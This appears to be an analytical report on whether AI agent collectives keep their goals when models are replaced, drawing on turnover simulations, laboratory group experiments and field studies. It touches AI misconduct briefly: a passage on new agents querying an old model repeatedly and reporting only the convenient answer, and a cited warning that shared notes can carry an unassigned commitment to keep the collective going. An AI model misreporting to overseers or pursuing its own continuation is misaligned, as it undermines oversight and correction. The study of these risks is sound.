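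*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, presents the most ambitious version of the argument, that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. Its founders could store complex values digitally, for example as AI systems that hold those values. Error correction would preserve the data, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. If a dispute arose about what the founders meant, the institution could run an archived mind from the founding period and ask it.

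A simple scheme shows how strong the protection of the data can be. Keep three copies of every bit and regularly reset any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a probability *p* of flipping between checks, the scheme fails only when at least two flip, which has the probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When *p* is one in a million, that comes to about three in a trillion. Nine judges who explain their goal to nine successors can't achieve an error rate nearly that low.

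But copying preserves a goal only while the copied mind stays in use. It solves the problem of instance turnover but not model replacement, because the operator then stops copying the old model. A language model's weights hold skills and dispositions together, so the operator can't move the old model's goals to its successor as a separate file, and an operator who wants the new model's skills has to take its dispositions too. A court of copied judges would keep its goal but never get better at law. Copying also preserves mistakes as faithfully as goals. Patel accepts a version of this point, arguing that even a firm of copies needs profits and losses to keep its internal plans realistic.

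### The missing witness

After the crash, nobody who took part in the old rulings is left to correct the new judges if they misread those rulings. Suppose the archive holds forty rulings on whether to strike down a law as unclear. Every law the old judges struck down had baffled both ordinary readers and lawyers, and every law they upheld was plain to both, so all forty rulings fit whether "unclear" means unclear to the public or unclear to lawyers. The forty-first case concerns a tax law that lawyers understand perfectly and hardly anyone else can follow. The defendant goes free under the first reading and to prison under the second.

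Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation, "quus", whose result is *x* + *y* when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers therefore don't show which operation they meant. Writing down a further rule for interpreting the first one doesn't help, because that rule needs interpreting too. In the solution Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, people count as following a rule when their answers agree with those of others in a community who can correct them.

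If the judges retire one by one, that community never disappears. When the tax case arrives, a new judge who takes the lawyers' reading may face eight colleagues who spent years discussing what the public could understand. After the crash, the nine newcomers can still correct one another, but only toward a reading that one of them already has. If they have different backgrounds, they might at least split over the case, and a dissent would show outsiders that the new judges had made a choice. Nine copies would probably agree, and their agreement would be very little evidence of what the old judges meant.

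Witnesses have weaknesses too. The old judges may never have thought about a law that only lawyers understand, in which case a survivor would be making up an answer. Mentoring can also pass on errors. Each retiring judge might hand down a slightly distorted version of the goal, and even with gradual replacement, nobody who took part in the early rulings would be left after nine years. Nine newcomers who read those rulings afresh might come closer to the original aim than nine taught the distorted version by colleagues. Witnesses can also come from outside the group. Clerks, and lawyers who had argued before the old judges, could describe how those judges used to think, just as hospital staff could describe how the old booking agents behaved.

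Losing every witness therefore matters most for practices that nobody wrote down and for readings that differ only in cases that haven't come up yet. It matters less for an explicit rule that covers the case at hand. New models learn from much of the same human writing as old ones, so they will read many instructions the same way. That makes bizarre readings such as "quus" unlikely, but a new model could still adopt either reading of "unclear", since both are sensible.

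### Asking the old model

An AI collective seems to have an answer to this that the court lacks. If the operator can still run the retired model with the old agents' saved context, someone can ask it about the tax law. Unlike an archive of rulings, it could respond to a case that nobody had foreseen.

Still, an archived model is an external store, and it does nothing until someone chooses to run it. People consult an archive when they are in doubt, so they won't consult it about something they have confidently misread. If the new judges take it as obvious that "unclear" means unclear to lawyers, they will decide the case without realizing they had a question to ask the archived model.

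The answer also depends on how someone asks the question. *The Artificial Self* points out that an AI asked about its preferences may have no settled ones, and that different approaches can draw out different answers. A user who can reset a conversation can also learn from each attempt, while the model remembers none of them. A new judge could therefore ask the old model about the tax case ten times and report only the convenient reply, whereas living colleagues would remember the earlier attempts. An operator could limit this by fixing the wording in advance and recording every query.

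New agents that ask a retired model about the group's goal must still interpret its reply. This problem is less serious than it seems, because they can ask follow-up questions until they have no doubts left, as they could with a living colleague. It is harder to decide whether they should be bound by the reply. The old model has no information about events after its retirement, and the overseers may since have changed the goal on purpose. If the new agents and the old model disagree, someone has to decide whether the agents have strayed from the goal or the model is out of date.

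An operator could send the old model every decision, or a random sample, and investigate each disagreement, rather than rely on the new agents to recognize when they are in doubt. This would catch misreadings that the new agents were confident about, provided the old model remained available and someone kept paying for it. It would also restore some of the overlap that wholesale replacement removed, since the new agents would have access to a model that had worked under the old practices.

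## Formal models of gradual and simultaneous replacement

How well nine new judges could carry on a court's work depends on how much the old judges wrote down, how readily the new ones accept it, and whether the old ones all left at once. A formal model lets a researcher vary each of these separately. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) presents the best-known model of this kind, a simulation in which an organization and its members learn from each other.

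### How March's model works

The model represents reality as 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. The organization also has a code, its official version of the facts, which stands for its rules, procedures and norms. In an AI collective, the nearest equivalent is the shared instructions and notes. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions.

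In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member switches to the code's view with probability *p*₁. March calls this socialization. At the same time the code learns from the members, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of this superior group disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability

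1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ,

where *k* is the number in the group who disagree minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.1 and three more members disagree than agree, the probability is 27 percent.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly, and members influence one another only through the code. Eventually every member agrees with the code, and learning stops because the code can learn only from members who differ from it. Their shared beliefs may still be wrong about many facts. March found that organizations knew the most in the end when the code learned quickly and the members learned slowly, because slow learners kept their unusual beliefs long enough for the code to adopt the correct ones.

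### What moderate turnover does

March then let each member leave with probability *p*₃ in each period and be replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Turnover lowered the members' average knowledge, since those who had been there longer knew more. It also made the code worse when members were socialized slowly, but a moderate amount improved the code when they were socialized quickly. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, made the simulation more realistic and also found that a little turnover helps and offsets the harm of fast socialization.

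Turnover matters more when reality changes. March ran a version of his model in which each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree and no one contradicted outdated beliefs. With 10 percent turnover per period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

These results come from repeated simulation. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, derived exact formulas for a simpler version, which has a single fact and, where turnover is involved, a single member. Let *p* be the probability that the member adopts the code's view in a period, and *u* the probability that a newcomer then takes over. The newcomer is right half the time, because this version has no neutral belief. A code that is right stays right,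 since it learns only from members who know better. The long-run probability *x* that the member is right therefore satisfies

*x* = (1 − *u*)[*x* + (1 − *x*)*p*] + *u*/2,

which gives

*x* = [*p* + (½ − *p*)*u*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*].

In an organization of one, every departure replaces the whole membership, so the formula shows how much repeated wholesale replacement lowers accuracy when the code survives. If replacement happens once in fifty periods on average, the member is right 98 percent of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 92 percent when *p* is 0.1. If it happens every period, the member is right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, because each member leaves before using what they learned. Accuracy depends on how long members stay compared with how long they take to learn. AI agents probably do well by this measure, since they read their instructions in minutes and a model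 usually stays in service for months.

Without turnover, an error can become permanent. Suppose the code starts wrong, the member starts right, and each learns from the other with probability one half. In a third of cases, the member adopts the code's error before the code learns the truth, and both stay wrong permanently. Jo also finds that an intermediate rate of turnover is best when reality changes. If the fact takes a new random value in one period out of ten, on average, and both learning probabilities are again one half, the best rate is about 26 percent per period. The member is then right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under either no turnover or complete turnover.

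### If everyone leaves and the code stays

The following calculation extends March's model to a case he did not study, in which all members leave at once. Suppose the organization has settled on a shared view that is right about 24 of the 30 facts. Then all fifty members leave, and fifty newcomers with random beliefs replace them.

Each newcomer is right about ten facts on average. The chance that even one of them beats the code's 24 is about one in a million, so the code is almost certain to survive their arrival unchanged. Meanwhile the newcomers learn from it. At first each differs from the code on about two thirds of the facts, and as long as the code doesn't change, the share after *t* periods is

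⅔(1 − *p*₁)ᵗ.

With *p*₁ at 0.1, this falls to 8 percent after twenty periods. With *p*₁ at 0.9, it is below 1 percent after two.

The reset may even improve the code. A newcomer who has adopted almost all of the code, but is still right about one of the six facts the code has wrong, is more accurate than the code. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the expected number of newcomers who are more accurate than the code stays above one from the 16th period to the 41st, so the code has many chances to improve. If *p*₁ is 0.9, the number is above one only once, after the first period.

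In this model, losing everyone at once does little lasting damage to an organization with a good code. The organization loses whatever its members knew that the code had not yet absorbed, which early on is nearly all of their knowledge.

Two of March's assumptions make this result look better than it should. First, only members who know more than the code contains can change it, so fifty ignorant newcomers can't rewrite it by force of numbers. A real rule book has that protection only if somebody can tell who knows better. Second, members never teach one another, so the model leaves out the main advantage of gradual replacement, the help of experienced colleagues.

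### If the newcomers are copies

A second extension of March's model gives all fifty newcomers the same beliefs, as if they were instances of one model. In March's simulations, turnover helps because newcomers are diverse, and copies have very little diversity. Among fifty independent newcomers, at least one is almost certain to be right about each of the six facts that the code has wrong, since the chance that all fifty miss a given fact is (⅔)⁵⁰, or less than two in a billion. Copies share the same beliefs, so on average they are right about only two of the six, and the code can't learn the other four from them, however long they stay.

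Copies can also change the code very quickly if their beliefs are more accurate than the code's, as a new model's might be. Suppose fifty copies are each right about 25 facts and the code is right about 24. The copies are right about all six facts that the code gets wrong, but wrong about five that it gets right. All fifty belong to the superior group and disagree with the code on the same eleven facts, so *k* is 50 for each of those facts. With *p*₂ at 0.1, the code has a 99.5 percent chance of switching on each one in a single period, so it will probably lose five correct beliefs and gain six.

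If only one such newcomer had joined 49 members who agreed with the code, *k* would have been 1 and the probability 10 percent. The newcomer would also have been learning from the code in the meantime. This is a reason for the hospital's booking team not to let new agents edit the standing instructions on their first day. A model that is better overall could improve most of the instructions and still delete the Friday recovery rehearsals.

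### When the memory is in the members

March's organization survives the loss of its members because it has a code. *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (Carley, 1992) simulates organizations whose memory lies in their members and in who advises whom. They face a long series of similar problems, each too complex for any one person to see all the relevant information, and each person decides from their own experience. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the problem could not be split into separate parts.

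Carley varied the rate of turnover but did not remove everyone at once. If everyone were replaced at once, the organization chart might still show who advises whom, but the new members would have no experience to pass along. An AI collective is more like Carley's organizations if its agents keep what they learn in their own contexts, and more like March's if they work from shared files.

### Matching workers to roles

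A group's memory includes knowledge of who is good at what, which psychologists call transactive memory. *Exploring the Effects of Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Xu, 2003) compares two sales teams. The members of a team that sells cosmetics can all have the same training, but a team that sells ice cream production lines needs salespeople, designers and engineers who know which colleague can answer which question. When a specialist leaves the second team, the team loses that person's expertise, and the replacement needs time to learn whom to ask. Xu argues that turnover isn't always harmful, and that its effect depends on the task and on the departing member's place in the network.

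Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put a number on a simple version of this problem. In a paper from October 2026, Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, considers *n* workers and *n* roles, where each worker suits exactly one role and nobody knows which. A trial tests one worker in one role and gives a reliable yes or no. Finding the whole assignment can take

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

trials, and no fixed procedure can guarantee to do it in fewer. Filling the first role takes at most *n* − 1 trials, because if all the others fail, the last worker must be the right one. The next role takes at most *n* − 2, and so on. Nothing cheaper is guaranteed because, in the worst case, every pair of workers needs a trial of its own to rule out that the two belong in each other's roles.

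If *k* workers leave together and *k* newcomers arrive, one suited to each vacant role, but no one knows who fits which, matching them can take another *k*(*k* − 1)/2 trials. Replacing twenty people at once can therefore take 190 trials. Replacing them in four batches of five takes at most 10 trials per batch, or 40 in total. Replacing them one at a time takes no trials, because each newcomer must fit the only vacancy.

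In general, replacing *n* workers in equal batches of *k* takes up to *n*(*k* − 1)/2 trials, so larger batches can require more trials. The advantage of small batches depends on the group keeping its record of who does what and on each newcomer suiting one of the vacant roles. An employer who lost all twenty workers but knew which candidate suited which post wouldn't need any trials either.

This matching problem doesn't arise when all twenty agents are copies of one model, because they are all equally good at any given role. But if the new model is bad at reviewing code, every copy is too, and swapping roles won't help.

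Copies have a different difficulty. Identical programs in identical situations do identical things, so they can't divide the work until something makes them differ. Sunehag illustrates this with two components that each receive one bit (a 0 or a 1) and must report whether the two bits differ. Without roles, both send their bit, compute the answer and report it, which takes 18 operations in total. If one sends its bit and the other reports the answer, the task takes 13.

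The agents can settle their roles the first time their bits differ, with the agent holding the 0 becoming the sender. This takes three extra operations once and saves five on every later task. They can also draw random proposals until the proposals differ, which reduces the total number of operations on average if there are at least seven tasks. Usually, an operator assigns the roles directly in each agent's instructions. The hospital's new agents could start work in the morning because their roles were listed in a file.

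### Restoring and rebuilding what was stored

In another of Sunehag's examples, a group keeps a piece of information in two places, a shared store and a participant's memory. When a new participant arrives, the next run copies the information from the store into the newcomer's memory. When someone wipes the store, the next run copies it back from memory. The group can survive any number of such losses if each run has the resources to do its job and make the missing copy, and finishes before the next loss. If both copies disappear together, the group can't recover the information.

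With staggered replacement, the hospital would have up to nineteen other agents' memories as backups. After a wholesale replacement, it has only the store until the new agents have read it, so the night of the replacement is a bad time to reorganize the files. An operator that ran its agents on GPT-5 and kept their instructions in OpenAI's stored-prompt feature faced a similar danger in late 2026, because the model and the feature had shutdown dates eleven days apart.

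Sunehag also calculates how much work it takes to replace a system when others rely on its answers. Suppose the hospital's other software depends on the booking system to know which of 5,000 appointment types can be double-booked, and no pattern predicts the answers. Sunehag calls these *T* incompressible responses, meaning no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Building a replacement that gives all the same answers by itself takes work proportional to *T*, because somebody has to write the whole list into it. If the old list stays readable, a small adapter that looks up each answer is enough, and its size doesn't grow with *T*.

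Sunehag proves that for some lists of answers, a short program can generate the list, but too slowly to answer each question within a set time. A replacement that has to meet the time limit without access to the old list must store at least about half a bit per answer.

A group's unwritten practices resemble such a list. The old agents' decisions in thousands of borderline cases came partly from their model's weights, and once the developer stops serving that model, an adapter has nothing to read. The operator can question the old model beforehand, but more cases require more questions. A goal that fits in one sentence is much easier to carry over, provided the new model makes the same decisions based on it.

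### The price of sameness

How much protection a group gets from having many readers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 21 agents (one more than the hospital has, to prevent ties) read a stored goal, each misreads it with probability 0.05, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the group goes wrong only when at least eleven misread it, which has the probability

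Σⱼ₌₁₁²¹ C(21, *j*) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²¹⁻ʲ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

where C(21, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents out of 21. That is about once in a billion. If the agents are perfect copies that always read alike, the vote adds nothing, and the group goes wrong 5 percent of the time.

Real groups lie between these extremes. Copies differ in their contexts and random choices, so some of their errors will be independent. But a reading that comes from the weights, like the choice between "unclear to the public" and "unclear to lawyers" in the court's tax case, will recur in nearly all the copies. People trained at the same school also share some misreadings, as do different models trained on much the same text.

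Even occasional shared readings remove most of the protection. If the 21 agents all follow a single shared reading one time in ten and read independently otherwise, the group's error rate is about 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200. That is more than four million times the rate for fully independent readers.

The pace of replacement affects whether anyone notices a shared error. Suppose a group of 21 agents decides by majority vote, and the old agents read the goal correctly in some type of case that the new model always misreads. If the operator replaces one agent at a time, the first new agent loses the vote by 20 to 1, which puts the disagreement on record. The group's decision doesn't change until the eleventh replacement, so the overseers have ten earlier chances to investigate. If the operator replaces everyone overnight, the first vote is 21 to 0 for the wrong reading, which looks like confident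 agreement.

### Applying the models to goals

These models all describe knowledge or roles, which differ from goals. March can score beliefs as right or wrong because his model includes a reality to compare them with. For goals, the closest substitute is what the founders or overseers wanted, and after a wholesale replacement the group may have no member who knows this. A newcomer's unusual belief about the facts may correct an error in the code, but one about the group's purpose departs from its goal, unless the overseers want the goal to change.

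Another small extension of March's model shows how much the outcome depends on having someone who can tell which members are right. In this version, the code holds the group's goal and follows the majority of all the members, whether or not they know better. If twenty copies arrive overnight and all disagree with one rule, *k* is 20, and with *p*₂ at 0.1 the rule has an 88 percent chance of changing in the first period. If a single copy who disagrees joins nineteen members who accept the rule, the majority supports the rule and it stays.

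Gradual replacement protects the rule only if newcomers accept it quickly enough relative to the rate of replacement. Suppose one copy replaces the longest-serving member in each period. Once the original members have gone, about five of the twenty members will disagree with the rule at any time if *p*₁ is 0.2. If *p*₁ is 0.05, about thirteen will, which is a majority.

The models also leave out motives. Their members don't try to protect a goal, quietly ignore one, or persuade each other to change it, although a conformity model of agent opinions covers mutual influence. Sunehag discusses goals only outside the theorems, warning that shared notes and role assignments can carry commitments that no user assigned into later tasks, including a commitment to keep the collective going. A store that preserves a group's proper goal through a replacement would preserve those commitments just as well.

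## Laboratory experiments on replacing members of human groups

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have replaced the members of small laboratory groups during experiments and recorded which habits survived. Unlike the simulated members in March's model, these people want to earn money, be right and get along with one another. They can also talk, so researchers can compare what newcomers learn from colleagues with what they learn from a written message.

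The groups are usually small, most participants are students, and a generation may last only a few minutes. The experiments also have to use habits and conventions as proxies for goals. A group that always picks a red card may do so because its members want money and think red pays better. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how practices survive than about how goals do. The same caution applies to experiments on conventions among language-model agents.

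### Replacing one member at a time

A fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to start an arbitrary tradition and see how long it would last. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe one version of the procedure. Two confederates working for the experimenters and one ordinary participant each estimated how far the light had moved. The confederates answered first and greatly exaggerated the distance. After thirty rounds, a new participant replaced one confederate, and after thirty more, another participant replaced the second. The replacements continued for ten generations.

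The exaggeration persisted for several generations after the second confederate left, but in every version the estimates eventually fell to the level of control groups that had never met a confederate. Each newcomer had two colleagues to learn from, so overlap between old and new members was not enough to preserve the tradition.

A tradition can fade like this without anyone rejecting it. Suppose the confederates exaggerate by 10 inches, and each newcomer settles on 80 percent of the average exaggeration of the two people already there. The first newcomer then exaggerates by 8 inches, the second by 7.2 and the tenth by only about 2.2. Each newcomer mostly followed the others but also trusted their own eyes a little. Jacobs and Campbell attributed such fading to "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions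 in Cultural Evolution*).

Weick and Gilfillan followed this up in 1971 with a study of traditions that helped people do a task. According to Caldwell and Eve, the groups in this study passed on an effective strategy for several generations but quickly abandoned a more complicated one. A newcomer who finds a method needlessly hard has a reason to look for a shortcut, even if the rest of the group favors the method.

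Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) ran an experiment without planting a tradition in the groups, described in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*. Groups of four students solved anagrams together and had to agree each time on whether to take a red card or a blue one. A solved red anagram paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. The 18 sessions used 278 students and lasted 10 to 15 generations each.

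The better choice depended on the length of the time-out, which stayed the same throughout a session. This table shows approximate earnings per person, based on about a minute per anagram.

| Time-out after blue | 12 minutes of red | 12 minutes of blue | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | Weakly preferred blue, with frequent changes |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly preferred red, but two groups later swung back toward blue |
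| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | All strongly preferred red by the fourth generation |

Four replacements are enough to remove all the founders. The preference for red in the three-minute groups therefore persisted after everyone who started it had been replaced, despite two temporary shifts toward blue.

### Why useful traditions last longer

Participants earned nothing by exaggerating the movement of a light, and what each newcomer saw contradicted the exaggeration. In the three-minute groups, choosing red raised everyone's pay, so newcomers' own experience supported what their colleagues told them. A group that forgot the habit might also rediscover it. A useful practice may therefore survive partly because people keep reinventing it, so its survival doesn't prove that the old members passed it on.

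Groups don't always rediscover the better choice, however. In two pilot sessions with two-minute time-outs, Baum and colleagues saw groups settle on blue, the worse choice. The experimenter eventually made them take some red cards, but the participants usually didn't notice that no time-out followed, and the groups went straight back to blue. Few participants in any session tried to time the time-outs and work out what they cost. A tradition of accurate advice typically began when one person guessed correctly.

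Children also drop useless steps when they learn from one another. Horner and Whiten found in 2005 that three- and four-year-olds copied everything an adult did to get a reward out of a box, including actions that served no purpose. In 2008 Flynn used the same task in eight chains of five or six children, with each child demonstrating it to the next. Caldwell and Millen report that the pointless actions soon disappeared and that most chains had reached the most efficient method by the last child. They add that children may copy other children less faithfully than they copy adults.

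This filtering works only if people can tell what is useful. Caldwell and Eve tested that by asking people to build tall towers from dry spaghetti and modeling clay. They ran twenty chains of five builders, who never met. Each builder saw only photographs of two earlier towers. The experimenters started every chain with photographs of towers they had built, which had either a square base or three legs. They told builders in half the chains that pay depended on the tower's height. They told the rest that each tower would first have to survive a series of structural tests, but they never carried out those tests.

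The last three builders in each chain never saw the first towers, but in the chains that expected tests they still copied the original design more than chance would predict. In the other chains they did not. The square design was worse. Among the chains that expected tests, later builders averaged 36.5 centimeters if their chain had started with the square design and 48.6 if it had started with three legs. Later builders had picked up the inferior design from photographs alone, because they couldn't be sure that another design would pay better.

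In these experiments, a practice was useful if it helped the members themselves, but a group's goal may serve other people instead. The hospital's goal protects patients, but it takes the booking team time every week, and its benefit shows only when the team would otherwise have lost a booking. A newcomer could see the Friday recovery rehearsals as pointless, like the actions that Flynn's children dropped. But Caldwell and Eve's result suggests that a newcomer who can't tell whether the rehearsals matter may copy the predecessors. Whether newcomers keep the rehearsals probably depends on whether they can see a reward for skipping them, such as faster releases.

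### Replacing a whole generation

Two experiments by economists come closer to the wholesale replacement of an AI collective, because the old players left before the new ones started. In the first, *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000; published in a journal in 2003), each pair of students played a game once, and then a new pair replaced them.

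In the game, players A and B each choose 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. If both choose 1, A earns 150 units of laboratory money and B earns 50. If both choose 2, B earns 150 and A earns 50. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. Both players want to match, but A prefers 1 and B prefers 2.

Each player left a recommended choice and a written explanation for a successor in the same role. Players also earned half of what that successor earned, which gave them a reason to advise well. In the main chain, successors could also read the full record of earlier choices and payoffs. Schotter and Sopher then started two more chains from the main chain's 52nd generation, one with most of the record removed and the other with no advice.

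| What successors received | Generations | Pairs that matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and the full record | 81 | 47 | 58% |
| Advice and the previous pair's play | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| The full record but no advice | 66 | 19 | 29% |

Advice clearly mattered more than the record. But two people tossing coins would match half the time, so the pairs with advice did little better than chance, and the pairs with only the record did much worse. Pairs failed to match mainly because players tended to hold out for the outcome they preferred. In the main chain, A chose 1 and B chose 2 in 27 of the 34 failures. Advice helped to overcome this. After rounds in which both players had chosen 2, A recommended 2 to the next player in 28 of 31 cases, even though A had earned the smaller share.

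Schotter and Sopher call it a puzzle that people took the advice at all, since their advisers knew almost nothing that wasn't in the record. Some of the written explanations were no help, including one that read only "May the force be with you". Yet players followed the advice about 70 percent of the time overall, and about half the time when it conflicted with the best choice given their own stated expectations. This may be because the record left open what to do next. It contained runs of both outcomes, as well as many failures, so a successor could draw different lessons from it, much as the new judges could read the old court's forty rulings in two ways. A recommendation to choose 2 gives the successor a definite choice, even if the adviser has no special insight.

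Advice did not keep a convention in place for long. Both players chose 2 in 17 of the main chain's first 24 generations, but in only one of the next 21, when pairs that matched usually both chose 1. Choosing 2 was common again in the last 15 generations. After a pair had matched on 2, the next pair did the same 63 percent of the time. If that rate held, this convention would have about a one percent chance of surviving ten successions. Each version of the experiment was a single chain, so a few unusual players could have affected every later generation.

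Predecessors may pass on caution as well as cooperation. *Trust and trustworthiness in games* (2025) describes a game in which one person sends money to another, who can return some of it. When players received advice from their predecessors, senders sent less, while recipients tended to return more. Advice may therefore fail to preserve a group's cooperative aims if outgoing members have become wary of trusting others.

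The second experiment tested whether it matters who else knows about the advice. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, used a minimum-effort game, in which the least effort anyone makes limits what the whole group can earn. Everyone chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. In a standard version of the game, a player who chooses *e* in a group whose lowest choice is *m* earns, in cents,

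60 + 20*m* − 10*e*.

Each player earns 130 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1. But a player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only 10 cents, so high effort is worthwhile only if everyone else also makes it.

Suppose a player in a group of eight thinks that each of the other seven will choose 7 with probability *r*, independently, and otherwise 1. Choosing 7 then pays more on average than choosing 1 only if

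130*r*⁷ + 10(1 − *r*⁷) > 70,

which means that *r*⁷ must exceed one half and *r* must exceed about 0.906. A player needs to be more than 90 percent confident in every single colleague.

Even a player who trusts private advice to choose 7 therefore needs to expect that the others received similar advice and also expect everyone to follow it. Chaudhuri and colleagues compared private advice with advice shared with everyone, and found that groups coordinated best when the experimenter also read the advice aloud. Hearing it together made the advice common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on.

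The hospital's goal has the same structure, because one agent that releases untested code can undo the care of nineteen others. Giving every agent a standing instruction which states that all of them have received it is close to reading the advice aloud. Handover notes from each old agent to its successor are more like private advice, as are the private notes that Station's lineages keep.

### What overlap adds

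None of these experiments tested the same tradition with and without overlap, so the value of overlap has to be estimated by comparing different tasks. The anagram groups show most clearly what old members do when they are present. Old members started instructing newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. The four members had to agree on every choice, so a confused newcomer delayed everyone's earnings. In 13 of the 72 generations with three-minute time-outs, the group also chose its less favored color once at the start to show the newcomer what happened. These newcomers sat through a time-out instead of just reading about it in a note, and they could ask questions while they waited.

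Old members sometimes taught newcomers false rules. Baum and colleagues had observers classify what members told newcomers, and about 10 percent of the rules in the two- and three-minute sessions were myths, against 4 percent in the one-minute sessions. One myth was that the time-outs lasted five minutes, which led newcomers to the better choice for the wrong reason. If the experimenters had cut the time-out to one minute, people who believed the myth would have had little reason to try blue again.

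People can pass on some knowledge without contact. In a 2009 experiment that Caldwell and Millen describe, successive participants built paper airplanes to fly as far as possible. Later planes flew farther than earlier ones, even when participants saw only the results of earlier attempts, without being taught or watching anyone fold. In their 2010 experiment, Caldwell and Millen varied how many people were together at once, and larger groups did not improve faster. Anyone who picks up a finished airplane can see most of its folds, but the hospital's new agents can't tell from the booking software which releases the old team held back or why. They would need an explanation from another source.

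### When only part of a team changes

Old members can also make a team less effective after a change because of transactive memory, the team's knowledge of who is good at what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues on groups that assembled electronics. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the task and performed better than those whose members had trained individually, which Liang and colleagues attributed to transactive memory. A group that loses all its members has to rebuild its transactive memory.

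*Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* (Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues, 2007) compared intact groups, groups that kept only some of their members and completely re-formed groups. In the partly changed groups, people tended to keep using the division of knowledge that the old members had developed, although it no longer matched the current members. This made the groups less efficient and hurt their performance. In a supplementary study, the researchers avoided the problem by asking the old members, before the task began, to reflect on what the group knew.

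How much turnover harms a group may depend on how its members communicate. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* reports an experiment with 109 four-person groups. In some groups, all members could talk to each other, while in others all messages went through one central member. Among the groups where all members could talk to each other, those with stable membership developed stronger transactive memory and performed better than those with turnover. A newcomer to such a group has to learn what each of three colleagues is good at, and all three have to learn about the newcomer.

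Small membership changes can also help a group. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that those that had hosted a temporary guest or had members miss sessions performed better. These changes were brief and the regular members came back, so the groups could benefit from the disruption without having to rebuild their transactive memory. Performance is a poor measure of goal continuity, though, because a visitor might help a group work better while drawing it toward a different aim.

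If the hospital replaced its agents gradually, it could run into the problem that Lewis and colleagues found. Suppose the old model was good at checking database changes and the new one is better at testing the screens patients use. After ten replacements, the ten remaining old agents might still send database changes to roles that new agents now hold. Replacing all twenty agents at once would remove the old agents' expectations, but the mistake could continue if the role file still described the old model's strengths. In either case, someone should test what the new agents are good at and update the file before they start work.

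## Field studies of organizations that lost staff gradually or all at once

Laboratory groups last a few hours at most and have no customers. Field studies cover years of work in real organizations, but turnover in those organizations was not randomly assigned. Most of these studies measure performance, which is only indirect evidence about goals.

### Ordinary turnover

In 2013, three research teams published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, on turnover and performance in whole workplaces. The teams reported the relationship as a correlation between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that workplaces that lost more people tended to do worse.

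*Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) found an overall correlation between turnover and performance of only −.03, but −.10 for customer service and −.12 for quality and safety. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) found a correlation of −.15. It was close to zero for dismissals of individual workers, presumably because employers mostly dismissed poor performers. *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, 2013) also found that performance was worse where turnover was higher, especially on measures close to the daily work.

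The three teams had used different evidence, with only 29 studies common to all of them. In *Collective turnover*, Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016) combined the three collections and added newer work. Across 121 studies, they found a correlation of −.04 between turnover and overall performance, so turnover accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the differences between workplaces. The correlation was −.03 for financial performance but −.22 for service quality, where turnover still accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences. The hospital's goal of never losing a booking is closer to service quality than to profit, so the overall average may understate the risk to a goal of that kind.

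A small average effect can also result from harms and benefits that cancel out. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) models a workplace where half the workers are badly suited to their jobs and more likely to leave. Suppose twenty people work there and four leave, three of them badly suited. If their replacements are drawn at random from the same mix, two of the four will be badly suited on average, so the number of badly suited workers falls from ten to nine. If all twenty leave, ten of their replacements will be badly suited on average, the same number as before. In this model, replacing everyone brings no benefit, and the harm from disruption is greatest.

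The calculation would change if the hospital used twenty copies of one model. If half of all available models suited its work, switching to one at random would be equally likely to produce twenty well-suited agents or twenty badly suited ones. The operator can improve those odds by testing a model first, which is much harder to do with twenty job applicants.

Zubanov and Shakina applied their model to two retail firms. The net cost of turnover was about zero in one and 1 percent of net sales in the other, which relied more heavily on what its workers knew.

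### Departures close together

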